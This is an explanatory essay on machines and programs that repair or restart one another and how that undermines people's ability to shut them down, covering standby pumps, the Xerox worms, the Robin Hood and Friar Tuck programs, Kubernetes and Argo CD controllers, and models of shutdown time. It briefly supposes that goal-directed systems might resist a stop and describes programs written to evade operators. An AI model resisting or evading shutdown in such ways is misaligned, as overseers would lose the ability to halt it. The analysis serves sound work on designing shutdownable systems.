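# Machines that maintain one another, and whether people can still shut them down

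## What are mutual maintenance and the ability to shut a system down?

Mutual maintenance, or peer repair, means that machines or programs detect faults in one another and restart, replace or repair the faulty one. Pump rooms and computer networks have long used it, and engineers now want to use it in places that people cannot easily reach, such as spacecraft, remote mines and large data centres. Shutdown ability is the ability of authorised people to bring a whole system to a safe halt in the time available and keep it halted. Mutual maintenance and shutdown ability can interfere with each other.

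Suppose two pumps keep a basement dry. Every ten seconds, each pump's controller checks whether the other pump is running and, if it isn't, sends it a start command. One night a brief electrical fault stops pump A, and B's controller restarts it without human help. The next morning solvent leaks into the basement and the pumps begin sending it into the river, so a technician switches A off. Within ten seconds, B's controller restarts it. The controller is working correctly both times, because it checks only whether A is running, not why it stopped.

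A repair loop is the cycle of checking for a missing or faulty unit and restoring it. The loop can respond only to the signals it receives, so if a deliberate stop and a breakdown produce the same signal, any fixed rule has to treat them alike and restart the machine after both or after neither. A more accurate sensor of the same kind doesn't help, and a faster loop makes things worse because the technician has less time to get to the other switch. Unless a designer supplies the information that somebody meant the machine to stop, the loop will undo deliberate stops as reliably as it mends faults. A sensor and a relay are enough to cause this problem, even in a machine that doesn't want to keep running. Systems with goals of their own might have a further reason to resist a stop.

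Ordinary industrial standby pumps often rely on less information than the pair in the basement. Chemical Processing's *Properly Trigger Standby Pumps* says the usual trigger is low pressure. In one of its cases, the pressure at the pump's outlet is at least 102 pounds per square inch while the pump runs and drops to 43 when it stops, and the article recommends starting the standby at 78. That is far enough from both figures that a real stoppage starts the standby but a momentary dip doesn't. However, the trigger can't distinguish a burnt-out motor from someone pressing the stop button, because the pressure falls to 43 in both cases.

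Xylem's *Duty-Standby Pumps Alternation*, a 2013 instruction manual, describes a real pair of machines in which the same signal can result from a fault or a deliberate shutdown. Two electronic drives, a "master" and a "slave", take turns running their pumps, and each sends the other a signal that is either high or low. The slave's signal goes low both when the drive trips on an alarm and when an operator presses Off on it. In either case, the master runs its own pump. It doesn't restart the slave's pump, but the pumping continues even if the operator wanted it to end. Pressing Off on the master stops both pumps, because the master stops its own and sends a high signal that stops the slave's.

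Even the better button has a weakness, because the high signal needs electricity. A drive without power can only send low, so the other pump starts when either drive loses its supply. With that wiring, a technician who pressed Off on the master and then cut its power as an extra precaution would start the slave's pump.

### The vocabulary of reliability

Redundancy means having spare units or paths that let a system keep working when some of its parts fail. The spares may run alongside the units they back up, or sit unused until needed, which engineers call cold standby. In *Concepts of Self-maintaining Robots and Their Design*, Shi and Veres (2021) mostly prefer cold standby for teams of robots in places such as nuclear waste sites, because an idle module doesn't wear and robots don't have to use battery power to carry it.

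Failover is the automatic switch to a spare. The *failover* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, ties it to "the failure or abnormal termination" of the active system. A normal termination should therefore not trigger a failover, so applying the definition requires knowing whether a termination was normal, which the slave drive's wire does not indicate.

Peers commonly detect failures using a heartbeat, a signal that a working unit sends at regular intervals. Shi and Veres call these "liveliness signals", and in their design the other robots infer that a robot has failed when it stops broadcasting them. This test is convenient because a failed machine doesn't have to do anything to be detected, but a machine that somebody has switched off also stops sending signals. A watchdog applies the same idea inside one device. It is a timer that restarts the device unless the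 software keeps resetting the timer, so the device restarts if the program freezes.

All of this protects best against faults that strike one unit at a time. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several units at once, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes as multiple failures "from shared root causes". *Common cause failures*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, lists vibration, temperature, contamination and bad maintenance among these causes. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of not working when needed. If their failures are independent, both are out 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared power supply, both are out roughly 1 time in 1,000, and a third pump on the same supply would barely reduce that risk. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute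 significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in nuclear plants.

### Four levels of mutual maintenance

Peers can do more for one another than send a start command, and what they do affects what an operator has to stop.

1. **Taking over work.** A spare does the failed unit's job, as in the Xylem pair. It never touches the failed unit, so locking that unit off doesn't end the work.
2. **Restarting software.** One program or server restarts another that has stopped.
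3. **Swapping modules.** A robot unplugs a dead battery, motor or processor from another robot and plugs in a spare.
4. **Making or fetching parts.** The machines replenish their own stock of spares, from a distant store or by manufacturing them.

A higher level of maintenance isn't always harder to stop than a lower one, because the levels use up different resources. A software restart consumes almost nothing, so machines can keep restarting one another indefinitely. Swapping modules uses up spares, so a team that can only swap will eventually run out. Making or fetching parts removes that limit, at least for as long as materials and transport are available.

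Shi and Veres give an exact definition of self-maintenance for robots that swap modules. A team is self-maintaining at robustness level *k* if, whenever no more than *k* modules malfunction at the same time, the robots can identify and replace all of them. They intend *k* as a measure of reliability, but if the robots diagnose a switched-off module as a failing one, it also measures how hard the team is to shut down, because the robots can replace the modules when an operator switches off *k* or fewer at once. Shi and Veres also observe that a team with no working manipulator arm has probably lost its ability to maintain itself, and they suggest that robots could collect spares from a shared station. It may therefore be easier for an operator to disable the arms or lock the station first. This would stop the robots from undoing later shutdowns by swapping parts, though it wouldn't halt any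 robot by itself.

### The parts of a complete stop

A shutdown has to reach every unit, halt it, bring it to a safe state and keep it halted. Engineers have worked on all four requirements for ordinary machinery, and their rules also apply well to machines that maintain one another, with one gap.

The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, the stop must override the machine's other functions, and the person who presses the button should not have to think through the consequences first. Each button stops the machinery within its "span of control", which is the whole machine by default. Designers may create separate spans where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or needlessly disrupt production.

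While an emergency stop is active, no start command may take effect on the operations it has stopped. In the basement, an emergency stop on pump A would therefore block the restart command from B. But it would not prevent a Xylem-style takeover if the second pump lay outside the stop's span, because the stop would not apply to that pump. When machines cover for one another, the span has to include every unit that could take up the work.

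How a machine should halt depends on what it is doing. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three stop categories; IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition with a 2021 amendment as current. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, give examples of each:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors immediately. Someone opens a safety guard, and the motor coasts to a halt.
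- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. The drum of a sugar centrifuge weighs tons and can break loose if it becomes unbalanced, so the drive must brake it as fast as possible before letting go.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. A load on a vertical axis comes to rest, and the motor goes on holding it up.

The same machine may need more than one of these, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* defines all three for a single robot arm. But an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Werner and colleagues point out that a vertical axis therefore needs mechanical brakes, because both categories end with the motor losing power and the load would otherwise drop.

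A safe state is one in which a system can be left without causing harm. As the hanging load shows, it may differ from having no power. ISO likewise notes that magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece, may have to stay on during an emergency stop. For other kinds of system, the safe state is much less obvious. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to halt in a safe state, but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that such rules rarely specify what would count as one.

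Repair loops most directly threaten the ability to keep a machine halted. Under ISO 13850, the stop holds until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself start the machine. Some control rooms have a switch position that keeps a machine stopped. On 18 April 1994, a worker at the Dresden nuclear power station in Illinois lost hold of a wire, which touched two live terminals and started an emergency cooling pump. An operator checked that reactor conditions were normal and moved the pump's switch to "Pull-To-Lock", which stopped the pump and prevented it from restarting. It stayed locked until the wiring was safe, about two and a half hours after the false start. ComEd's *Inadvertent Auto Start of 2A Core Spray Pump Due to Personnel Error* (1995) also records that, with the pump out of service, the plant had 24 hours before a forced shutdown. The plant's rules set this limit because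 a locked pump cannot start in an emergency.

### Why reliability and shutdown ability can conflict

A single point of failure is a part whose loss brings down the whole system. If both basement pumps draw power through one circuit breaker, a fault in the breaker floods the basement, so a careful engineer gives each pump its own supply. The technician, who used to be able to stop both pumps by opening that breaker, can then no longer stop them with a single action. She is trying to bring about a common-cause failure, which is one event that disables every unit together, and the engineer has worked to make such events rare.

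The same is true of a central control computer or a shared store of spares. Removing these weak points can also remove the off switch, even if nobody decides to remove it. However, some single points of failure are poor places to stop a system. Cutting a machine's only coolant line would stop the machine by wrecking it, and a robot that loses its only radio link may keep working with nobody able to call it back.

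Still, a system can be both fault-tolerant and possible to shut down if its repair loop can distinguish a unit that has failed from one that an authorised person has ordered to stop. Designers can add a deliberate-stop record, which is an authenticated note that a unit is off on purpose, or give each unit a lease, which is a permission to run that expires unless someone renews it.

Ships already use simpler versions. Course material from SAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences, describes ships' cooling systems in which a standby pump starts automatically if the running pump fails or loses pressure. If someone stops the running pump from any of its start/stop positions, the control system registers a human command and keeps the standby off. It does this even if the person pressed the button by accident, so the system is slightly less reliable in exchange for letting people stop the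 pumps.

The Xylem manual also describes how an installer can connect one remote start/stop switch to both drives in parallel. Each pump still takes over if the other fails, but an operator can now stop both with one switch. A break in the shared wiring would presumably stop both pumps as well, so this remedy reintroduces a single point of failure.

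## What happens when operators try to stop programs that restart one another?

Programs that maintain one another can be harder to stop than a machine in a known location, such as a pump, because a program can replace a missing partner with a new copy on another computer, which the operator then has to find. Engineers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center met this problem around 1980 in programs they called worms.

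### The Xerox worms

The center had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and many sat idle at night, running a memory test. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe how they used these idle machines to run worms. A worm was a single computation spread over several computers, and they called the part on each computer a segment. The name came from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which nobody can kill a "tapeworm" program because its remaining parts replace any part that stops.

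The real worms also replaced their missing parts, in four steps:

1. Each segment kept a list of all the others and regularly sent each of them its status.
2. If a segment stayed silent for too long, the others presumed it dead and struck it off their lists.
3. The remaining segments gave one machine the job of finding a replacement. It went through the network's addresses in order, asking each computer whether it was idle.
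4. When a computer answered yes, the segment asked it to restart and load a program over the network. The program it then sent was a copy of itself.

Each segment reported to every other, so a worm of *n* segments sent *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round, or 12 for four segments and 9,900 for a hundred. Many worms had only three or four segments, which was enough to survive the loss of one machine.

In the simplest design, every segment carried both the program and the number of machines the worm should occupy, so a single surviving segment could rebuild the rest.

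Anyone could restart a computer to take it back from the worm. The other segments then detected that one had stopped responding and started a replacement on another machine, just as they would have after a crash. Restarting was therefore enough for people who only wanted the worm off their own computers, but it didn't stop the worm.

Nobody could seize control of a running Alto over the network, so a worm could take over an idle machine only if that machine accepted its request to restart. A crashed Alto had no program running to accept the request, so the worm could replace it with another machine, but only a person at the crashed Alto could restart it.

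### The night a worm failed

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to exercise the repair mechanism. When they came back in the morning, dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine, loaded its program and crashed the machine again. The worm was still short of a segment, so it kept looking for another computer.

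Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted while moving between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly. If so, the repair loop was working as designed but made the damage worse, because each attempt to replace a missing segment crashed another healthy computer. People who restarted the crashed machines unknowingly made them available to the worm again.

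Stopping the program by hand looked hopeless. Its live segments were running somewhere in a large building, nothing showed which machines they were on, and some of the computers were in rooms that were locked that morning. Even someone with all the keys would have had to stop every live segment, because any she missed could spread to more machines while she searched.

Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate control program to send a packet, a short network message, that ordered every running segment to stop regardless of what it was doing. All worm activity stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building that people had to restart in person.

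The packet worked because Shoch and Hupp didn't need to know where the segments were, and because it left no segment running that could rebuild the others. But it also required the faulty program to still respond to it. If the corruption had damaged the code that handled the packet instead of the start-up code, the affected copies would presumably have kept running.

### How a network split doubled a worm

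The worms had to judge whether a silent segment was gone, and Shoch and Hupp had trouble getting this right. Some worms were "high strung" and might declare a segment gone after one lost message, then recruit a replacement. If the old segment was still there, the worm later had to remove it. Other worms reacted so slowly that they always had too few segments, and a few died out.

Better timing doesn't help when the network splits in two. Shoch and Hupp describe a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable, connected through a repeater, a device that passes signals along. If someone disconnects the repeater, each segment stops receiving signals from the other, treats it as failed and starts a replacement on another computer. There are now two complete worms on four computers. Reconnecting the repeater doesn't undo this, and the network then has too many machines running worm programs.

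Likewise, if a break divides a larger worm of *n* segments into two groups and each finds enough idle machines, both grow back to *n*, for a total of 2*n*. Three groups would make 3*n*. A link that works in only one direction can cause similar trouble, because one segment may receive every report while another receives none and looks for a replacement.

A split is also a bad time to send a stop packet, because it would reach only the segments on the sender's side of the break. The other side might by then hold a complete worm, which would still be running after someone repaired the cable.

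Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. They also added a self-destruct rule, under which a segment that continually had trouble receiving reports from the others treated itself as the source of the trouble and shut down. This reverses the usual response to silence, and it works without a stop message having to arrive. The rule best suits a computer with a faulty connection. It might not help if the network split cleanly, because each segment would soon be receiving good reports from its new partner.

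Their other safeguard was a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the local network and logged what each segment did. If a worm grew past certain limits, the watcher could automatically shrink it or shut it down. After the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly until people deliberately stopped them. Some ran for weeks, and one ran for more than a month.

Shoch and Hupp sometimes turned off a worm's repair loop. They used a three-segment worm to load a test program onto as many as 120 computers and measure how well each pair could communicate. They disabled worm maintenance during the measurements to avoid disturbing the results. Afterwards, they could turn it back on to rebuild the group if any machines had died. An operator who wants to stop a worm permanently could also begin by turning off repair, since she can then stop the segments one at a time, as slowly as she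 likes.

### Robin Hood and Friar Tuck

The Xerox worms restarted their missing parts for reliability, but in a well-known piece of computing lore, two programs restarted each other to frustrate the operator. Bennett (1995) sent the story, titled *A Classic Tale*, to a humour mailing list at MIT after several other people had forwarded it. It is set in the mid-1970s, and people may well have embellished the details as they retold it.

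As the story goes, support staff at Motorola found a serious security hole in CP-V, a Xerox operating system that let many people share one computer. They reported it, but Xerox didn't fix it for months. To make their point, they wrote two programs, Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, which used the hole to take over Xerox's development computer. Tape drives rewound in the middle of jobs, and the card reader divided each deck of punched cards into two piles.

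The system's developers found the two programs and killed Robin Hood. Friar Tuck detected this and started a new copy of Robin Hood within a few milliseconds, and Robin Hood would have done the same for Friar Tuck. Killing them one at a time would have worked only if someone had killed the second program within those few milliseconds, and typing a command takes hundreds of times longer.

So the developers crashed the whole computer, which stopped both programs at once. But the programs had altered the stored copy of the operating system that the computer loaded when it started, adding themselves to the list of programs to launch, so they started again when the computer came back up. The crash would have been enough if they had existed only in the computer's working memory.

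The staff finally stopped Robin Hood and Friar Tuck by starting the computer from a clean tape and reinstalling the core of the operating system. The tape let them run the computer without either program, and the reinstallation replaced the altered copy of the core. Without the reinstallation, both programs would presumably have returned at the next ordinary start-up. The security hole remained until Xerox released a fix not long afterwards.

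### Kubernetes and the desired number of copies

Automatic restarts are now an ordinary part of running software. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, runs programs on groups of computers called clusters and replaces copies that fail. It calls each running copy a Pod.

*Controllers*, a page in the official Kubernetes documentation, compares the method to a thermostat. The temperature someone sets is the desired state, the room's temperature is the current state, and the thermostat turns equipment on or off to bring the room closer to the set temperature. A Kubernetes controller is a program that likewise brings part of a cluster closer to its desired state. The relevant controller compares the desired number of copies with the actual number.

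Suppose an operator has asked for three copies of a web server, as in the worked example in Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*.

| What the operator does | Desired copies | Actual copies | How the controller responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | Does nothing |
| Deletes one copy | 3 | 2 | Starts one |
| Deletes all three at once | 3 | 0 | Starts three |
| Sets the desired number to zero | 0 | 3 | Stops all three |

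According to the Kubernetes documentation, a ReplicationController replaces copies of a program that are "deleted or terminated for any reason". If an operator deletes a copy, the controller therefore starts another.

Killing Robin Hood and Friar Tuck at the same moment would have stopped them, at least until the next restart. Deleting all three copies at once doesn't work here, because the controller that replaces them is separate and keeps running. Killing the controller may not work either, because Kubernetes can be set up so that another part of the system takes over a failed controller's work.

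Operators can stop the program by setting the desired number of copies to zero. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Manual Scaling for a Deployment* gives this as the way to suspend a program without deleting its configuration. The controller keeps enforcing that number, so if somebody starts a stray copy with the same identifying labels, the controller deletes it.

Deleting a copy can temporarily increase the number of running copies. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, the replacement starts immediately, even if the old copy hasn't finished shutting down. Someone who deletes one of three copies may therefore briefly have four. The documentation suggests a different kind of controller for people who need a firm upper limit.

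### When a second controller restores the old number

A desired number of zero lasts only until something changes it back. Many clusters have other programs that can do so.

Argo CD is a tool that makes a cluster match configuration files in Git, a system for storing successive versions of files. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes an optional "self-healing" setting, off by default, that reverses changes people make directly in the cluster. Suppose the setting is on, the file in Git asks for three copies of a program, and an operator sets the number in the cluster to zero. The cluster's controller stops all three copies. Argo CD then changes the number back to three, to match the file, and the controller starts three new copies. Both Argo CD and the controller are working correctly, and the same thing will happen however often the operator repeats the command. To keep the copies stopped,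 she has to change the number in the file to zero, which Argo CD will then apply to the cluster.

A colleague can also undo a stop by reapplying an old configuration file. The Kubernetes documentation warns that this overwrites the number of copies of a program that somebody else has set by hand.

A program may also have an autoscaler, a controller that periodically adjusts the desired number of copies to match demand, as Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains. If an operator cuts ten copies to two, the autoscaler may soon restore all ten, and Kubernetes advises against setting the number by hand while an autoscaler is managing it. However, autoscalers have traditionally left a program alone once someone set its number to zero, so an operator could still stop the program completely.

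This worked because only a person could set the number of copies to zero; an autoscaler could not. Kubernetes' *KEP-2021*, a design document, points out that a zero becomes ambiguous once autoscalers can also choose it. They might do so to avoid paying for expensive processors when there is no work. Kubernetes turned that ability on by default in version 1.37, in September 2026.

Kubernetes (2026) addresses this with a record called ScaledToZero, which the autoscaler writes when it shuts down the last copy of a program itself. It starts the program again only if the record is there. A lost record can therefore leave a program idle when people need it, and Kubernetes warns that this can happen after a return to an older version that doesn't use the record. For someone trying to stop a program, this is a better failure than an unwanted restart.

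The record still seems to leave a gap. Suppose the autoscaler has already shut down an idle program, and an operator then sets the number to zero to keep it off. Because the number was already zero, the record still marks the stop as automatic. By the documented rules, the autoscaler would start the program again when work arrived, so the operator would have to remove the autoscaler as well.

GitLab, which makes software for programmers, had to add the exception for zero to its own controller, which maintains GitLab's product on Kubernetes. When people shut down parts of the product to make or restore a backup, they set the replica counts to zero, and the controller used to overwrite that setting. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* changes the controller to leave a manual zero in place. The test plan sets three components to zero and then checks both GitLab's controller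 and the autoscaler, because either could have restored the old number.

### Finding every copy of the instruction

In all these cases, a stop lasts only if operators change every copy of the instruction that the repair loop enforces. Killing Robin Hood did not change the instruction. Setting a number to zero in the cluster changes the copy there but not the one in Git.

Some copies are easy to miss. Kubernetes has a special type of program, the static Pod, that doesn't take its orders from the central system. A small agent on each computer reads a local folder and runs whatever the files there describe. Kubernetes' *Create static Pods* demonstrates what happens when an operator tries to stop one:

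- She deletes it through the central system. The system reports that it has deleted the Pod, but the Pod is still running.
- She logs in to the computer and stops the program there. The agent soon restarts it, and when she checks after 20 seconds, it is running again.
- She moves the file out of the folder. The program stops and stays stopped.

Renaming the file may not stop the program. The agent reads every file in the folder whose name doesn't begin with a dot, so changing "web.yaml" to "web.yaml.off" would leave the instruction in force. Kubernetes warns that an outdated backup in the same folder can silently take effect in place of the current file, so an operator who removed the original but left the backup would probably find the program still running.

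The Xerox worms were harder to stop because every segment held the instruction and nobody knew where the segments were. A Kubernetes operator can look through the configuration, the autoscalers, the Git files and the local folders, but she can't confirm a stop by checking once, right after giving the command. Autoscalers run every 15 seconds by default, and other loops may be slower, so she has to check again after the slowest loop has had time to run.

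## How much longer does it take to stop machines that repair one another?

Operators who can't switch off a repair loop may still be able to shut the machines down faster than they repair one another. Robin Hood and Friar Tuck restarted each other within milliseconds, which left no time to type a second command, but a robot that takes hours to replace a motor leaves plenty. Three simple models estimate how long a shutdown takes when operators switch units off one by one, send a single command to all of them, or stop supplying parts. These models are only illustrations, because real systems break most of their assumptions and the true time can then be far longer or far shorter.

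### Switching off one unit at a time

Suppose operators disable running units one at a time, at an average rate *s*, while the units still running restore stopped units, also one at a time, at an average rate *m*. The time each job takes is random and exponentially distributed, so the chance that it finishes in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already taken. Units don't fail on their own, and once the last one stops, no unit is left to restore the others.

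The repair ratio, *r* = *m*/*s*, is the average number of units the peers can restore in the time operators take to disable one.

Start with four running units. None of them needs repair, so operators take 1/*s* on average to get from four to three. Getting from three to two takes another 1/*s* of work, but meanwhile the peers restore *r* units on average, and after each restoration the operators have to get from four to three again. Later steps work the same way, so the average times are:

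- four units to three: 1/*s*
- three to two: (1 + *r*)/*s*
- two to one: (1 + *r* + *r*²)/*s*
- one to none: (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³)/*s*

The steps add up to (4 + 3*r* + 2*r*² + *r*³)/*s*. A group of two has only the first two steps, which add up to (2 + *r*)/*s*.

If operators disable one unit every 10 minutes and a restart takes one minute, *r* is 10. Stopping four units then takes about 206 hours on average, against 40 minutes without repair. After the first unit stops, the next event is a restart ten times out of eleven. The chance that the operators disable three more units before the peers restart any is 1 in 1,331.

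Larger groups are much worse:

| Units | Average time without repair | Average time with one-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 20.5 hours |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 206 hours |
| 5 | 50 minutes | 86 days |
| 6 | 60 minutes | 2.3 years |

Slow repair barely delays the shutdown. If each repair takes five hours, *r* is 1/30 and disabling all four units takes about 41 minutes, one minute longer than with no repair at all. When restarts take one minute, a crew that disables a unit every 2 minutes instead of every 10 cuts the average time for all four by a factor of more than 200, to about 52 minutes.

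### The threshold at *r* = 1

For a large group of *n* units, the average time is close to *n*/((1 − *r*)*s*) when *r* is below 1, so doubling the number of units roughly doubles the time. When *r* is above 1, the average time is close to *r*ⁿ⁺¹/((*r* − 1)²*s*), so each extra unit multiplies the time by about *r*.

If operators still disable one unit every 10 minutes, shutting down 100 units takes about 17 hours without repair. It takes 6 days at *r* = 0.9, 35 days at *r* = 1, and 29 years at *r* = 1.1. An engineer who slightly improved repair speed without thinking about shutdown could therefore make a slow shutdown impossible in practice.

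With four units, the same three ratios give about 90, 100 and 111 minutes, with no sharp jump, so someone who tested a small prototype would see nothing alarming. Epidemics have a similar threshold between outbreaks that die out and outbreaks that persist. Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013) point out in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* that many real epidemics don't fall clearly on either side of it.

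Storage engineers use almost the same calculation to estimate reliability. In *A Case for Redundant Arrays of Inexpensive Disks (RAID)*, Patterson, Gibson and Katz (1988) considered 100 disks that each last 30,000 hours on average. Without spare copies, the first failure comes after about 300 hours, or less than two weeks. If each disk has a mirror copy and a failed disk takes an hour to replace, the array lasts 4.5 million hours on average, or more than 500 years, because both disks of a pair have to fail within about an hour of each other. If the failures are instead caused by an operator switching machines off, the same effect enormously delays the shutdown.

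The 500-year figure depends on disks failing independently. Patterson and colleagues mention that an earthquake or a power surge might break that assumption.

### How the timing assumptions change the answer

In the four-unit example, the shutdown time averages 206 hours but varies widely. The operators have about an 11% chance of finishing within a day, a less than 1 in 200 chance of finishing within an hour, and a 5% chance of needing more than 26 days. The times vary so much because all four units are running again after most failed attempts, so each attempt is nearly a fresh start. Schapira and Valesin (2015), in *Extinction time for the contact process on general graphs*, prove a general result of this kind for epidemics that spread fast enough. As the network grows, the time until the infection disappears, divided by its average, approaches an exponential distribution.

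Greenan, Plank and Wylie (2010), in *Mean time to meaningless*, object to using averages like these for storage systems. One archival system was estimated to last an average of 1,400 years before losing data, but that average is very little help in judging the risk in its first ten years. They also object to assuming that times are exponentially distributed, because a real disk repair has a minimum duration and usually a maximum.

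The second objection can completely change the estimated shutdown time. If operators disable a unit exactly every 10 minutes and each restart takes exactly one minute, the peers always restore one unit nine minutes before the next goes down, so the operators never finish. The model's 206-hour estimate depends entirely on runs in which several quick disablings happen to coincide with slow restarts. If repairs take exactly five hours instead, the peers restore nothing in time and all four units are off after 40 minutes.

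The model also limits the peers to one repair at a time. If each running unit can instead work on a different stopped one, the average time to stop four units roughly doubles, to 407 hours, because two running units can then repair two stopped units at the same time.

In a large group, parallel repair can defeat operators even when each repair is slow. In another example with 100 units, operators disable one every 10 minutes, and each repair takes 100 minutes on average. With one repair at a time, *r* is 0.1 and the operators finish in about 18.5 hours. With parallel repair, they make progress until about ten units are down. Ten peers are then making repairs, and together they restore one unit every 10 minutes, as fast as the operators disable them. About 90 units keep running, and in practice the operators never finish.

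Epidemics in which everyone can infect everyone else can also take a long time to die out. According to *Cutoff for the logistic SIS epidemic model with self-infection* (2024), an epidemic above the threshold moves quickly to a steady level and stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with the population. The repair ratio should therefore use the combined repair rate of all the peers, which depends on how many units are down, rather than just the time one peer takes to restart another.

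### Which machines can restart which

Mathematicians have studied closely related problems using the contact process, a model of an infection that people can catch repeatedly. Each infected person recovers at one fixed rate and infects each neighbour at another. For machines that maintain one another, an infected person corresponds to a running machine, recovery to stopping, infection to restarting a neighbour, and the end of the epidemic to the last machine stopping.

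In the contact process, each machine has its own chance of stopping, as if it had its own operator. Schapira and Valesin recount that, in networks where no machine has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the average time to stop the whole network grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines if restarts are slow enough. When the restart rate is above the threshold, the average time grows exponentially with the number of machines, as it does when a single crew works through them.

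In *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?*, Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2015) study a health service that can treat only a limited number of people at once, which is closer to a small crew of operators. The infection can spread along any link between an infected person and a healthy one, so the key quantity in their model is the number of these links. The network's CutWidth is the largest number of them present at any moment if the health service treats people in the best possible order and nobody is reinfected.

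For 100 machines in a row, where each can restart only its immediate neighbours, the CutWidth is 1. Operators start at one end and work along the row, so only the machine they stopped most recently has a running neighbour. The one-at-a-time model describes this case exactly. If every machine can restart every other, the CutWidth is 2,500, because when half the machines are off, each of the 50 running machines is linked to all 50 stopped ones.

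Drakopoulos and colleagues prove that, in networks where each machine has a limited number of neighbours, the average time to stop the machines can grow exponentially whatever the crew does. This can happen if the CutWidth grows in proportion to the number of machines and the crew's capacity is below a certain multiple of the CutWidth. A crew can finish in an average time of at most 26 times the number of machines divided by its capacity if that capacity is at least four times the CutWidth and also above a minimum that rises slowly with the size of the network.

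The order in which a crew stops the machines also matters. *An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2014) describes a method that concentrates all the effort on one infected person at a time and treats any new infection before moving on. Sometimes the method begins by waiting. For example, if a crew has stopped every second machine in a row of 100, there are 99 links along which a running machine could restart a stopped one. The crew would lose little by letting the stopped machines restart and then working through the row from one end.

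These results assume that the crew always knows which machines are running and can switch its effort instantly. Shoch and Hupp did not know which machines were running on the morning their worm failed, so they would have done worse than these results predict.

Tightly linked groups can also make an infection last longer. *How communities help epidemics persist* (Komjáthy, Seiler and Valesin, 2026) studies networks built from communities in which everyone is linked to everyone else. An infection can survive for a very long time inside one large community and spread from there to others, even if it has died out in most of the network. If some communities are large enough, the infection can last for a time exponential in the size of the whole network, however slowly it spreads along each link. But a sufficiently slow infection dies out if very large communities are rare enough.

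For machines, the largest cluster that can repair itself may therefore matter more than the average one. A rack of servers that can all restart one another could outlast the rest of a data centre and then restart it. Limiting the size of such clusters should make it easier to shut every machine down.

Operators might also use the same mathematics to shut the machines down faster. *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence* (Chatterjee, Sivakoff and Wascher, 2025) compares two ways of isolating infected people. If each infected person decides alone when to isolate, the epidemic can last for a nearly exponential time on networks where a few people have very many contacts, no matter how quickly people isolate. If each healthy person can also isolate infected neighbours, and does so faster than the infection spreads, the epidemic ends within a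 time roughly proportional to the population. By analogy, a stopped machine could stop its running neighbours, as long as its controller still has power. If stops spread along each link faster than restarts, the whole network would shut down quickly.

A repair may also spread corrupted software. Ishida's *Dynamics of Self-Repair Networks of Several Types* models computers that repair one another by copying their software. In the model, a contaminated computer that tries to repair its neighbour contaminates it. The corrupted Xerox worm seems to have done something similar. Faster repair helps such a network only if the computers doing the copying are mostly healthy.

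### Sending one command to every unit

A single command avoids the race if it reaches every unit before any of them can restore another, but this is hard to achieve in a large group. If each of 100 units independently responds to the command with probability 0.99, all of them stop only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With a probability of 0.999, they all stop 90% of the time. For a 99% chance of a complete stop, each unit can miss only about 1 command in 10,000.

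One surviving machine in a group of 100 matters more if it can restart the others. If it can't, the other 99 stay off while an operator finds it, which may take ten minutes. But if it can restart them, with one-minute restarts and each running machine working on a different stopped one, all 99 are running again in about nine minutes on average. An operator who needs ten minutes to reach the survivor would find the whole group running.

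Sending the command again would help, provided it arrived before many units had been restarted. If the two attempts were independent, a unit with a 1% chance of missing each command would miss both only 1 time in 10,000, and the chance of a complete stop would rise from 37% to 99%. However, a unit that missed the first command because its receiver was broken would miss the second as well.

Failures to respond may also be linked across units. Suppose all 100 units run the same receiving software, and 1% of the time a fault in it keeps them all from responding to the command. Each unit still responds with probability 0.99, but now all 100 stop 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, the operators face 100 running machines instead of one or two. The reliability of a single unit is the same whether failures are linked or independent, so a test has to send the command to the whole group to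 tell the two cases apart.

### Withholding spares and maintenance

People can also stop a group by no longer maintaining it. This is slow, and it works only if the machines depend on something from outside, such as spare parts.

Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, describes a proposed orbital data centre with 200 computing cartridges. The paper assumes that each cartridge has a yearly failure hazard of 0.12, which gives an average of 24 random failures a year. Robots would replace the failed cartridges from a stock of 21 spares, which has about a 99% chance of lasting the six months between deliveries.

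If deliveries stop just after someone has filled the stock, the 21 spares last 21/24 of a year on average, or about 10.5 months, and usually between 8 and 13. All 200 cartridges keep running until then. After that, failed cartridges are not replaced, and at a constant hazard of 0.12 per year the number still running halves in about 5.8 years. Half of the data centre's computing capacity would remain more than six and a half years after the last delivery. The last cartridge would fail after about 49 years on average.

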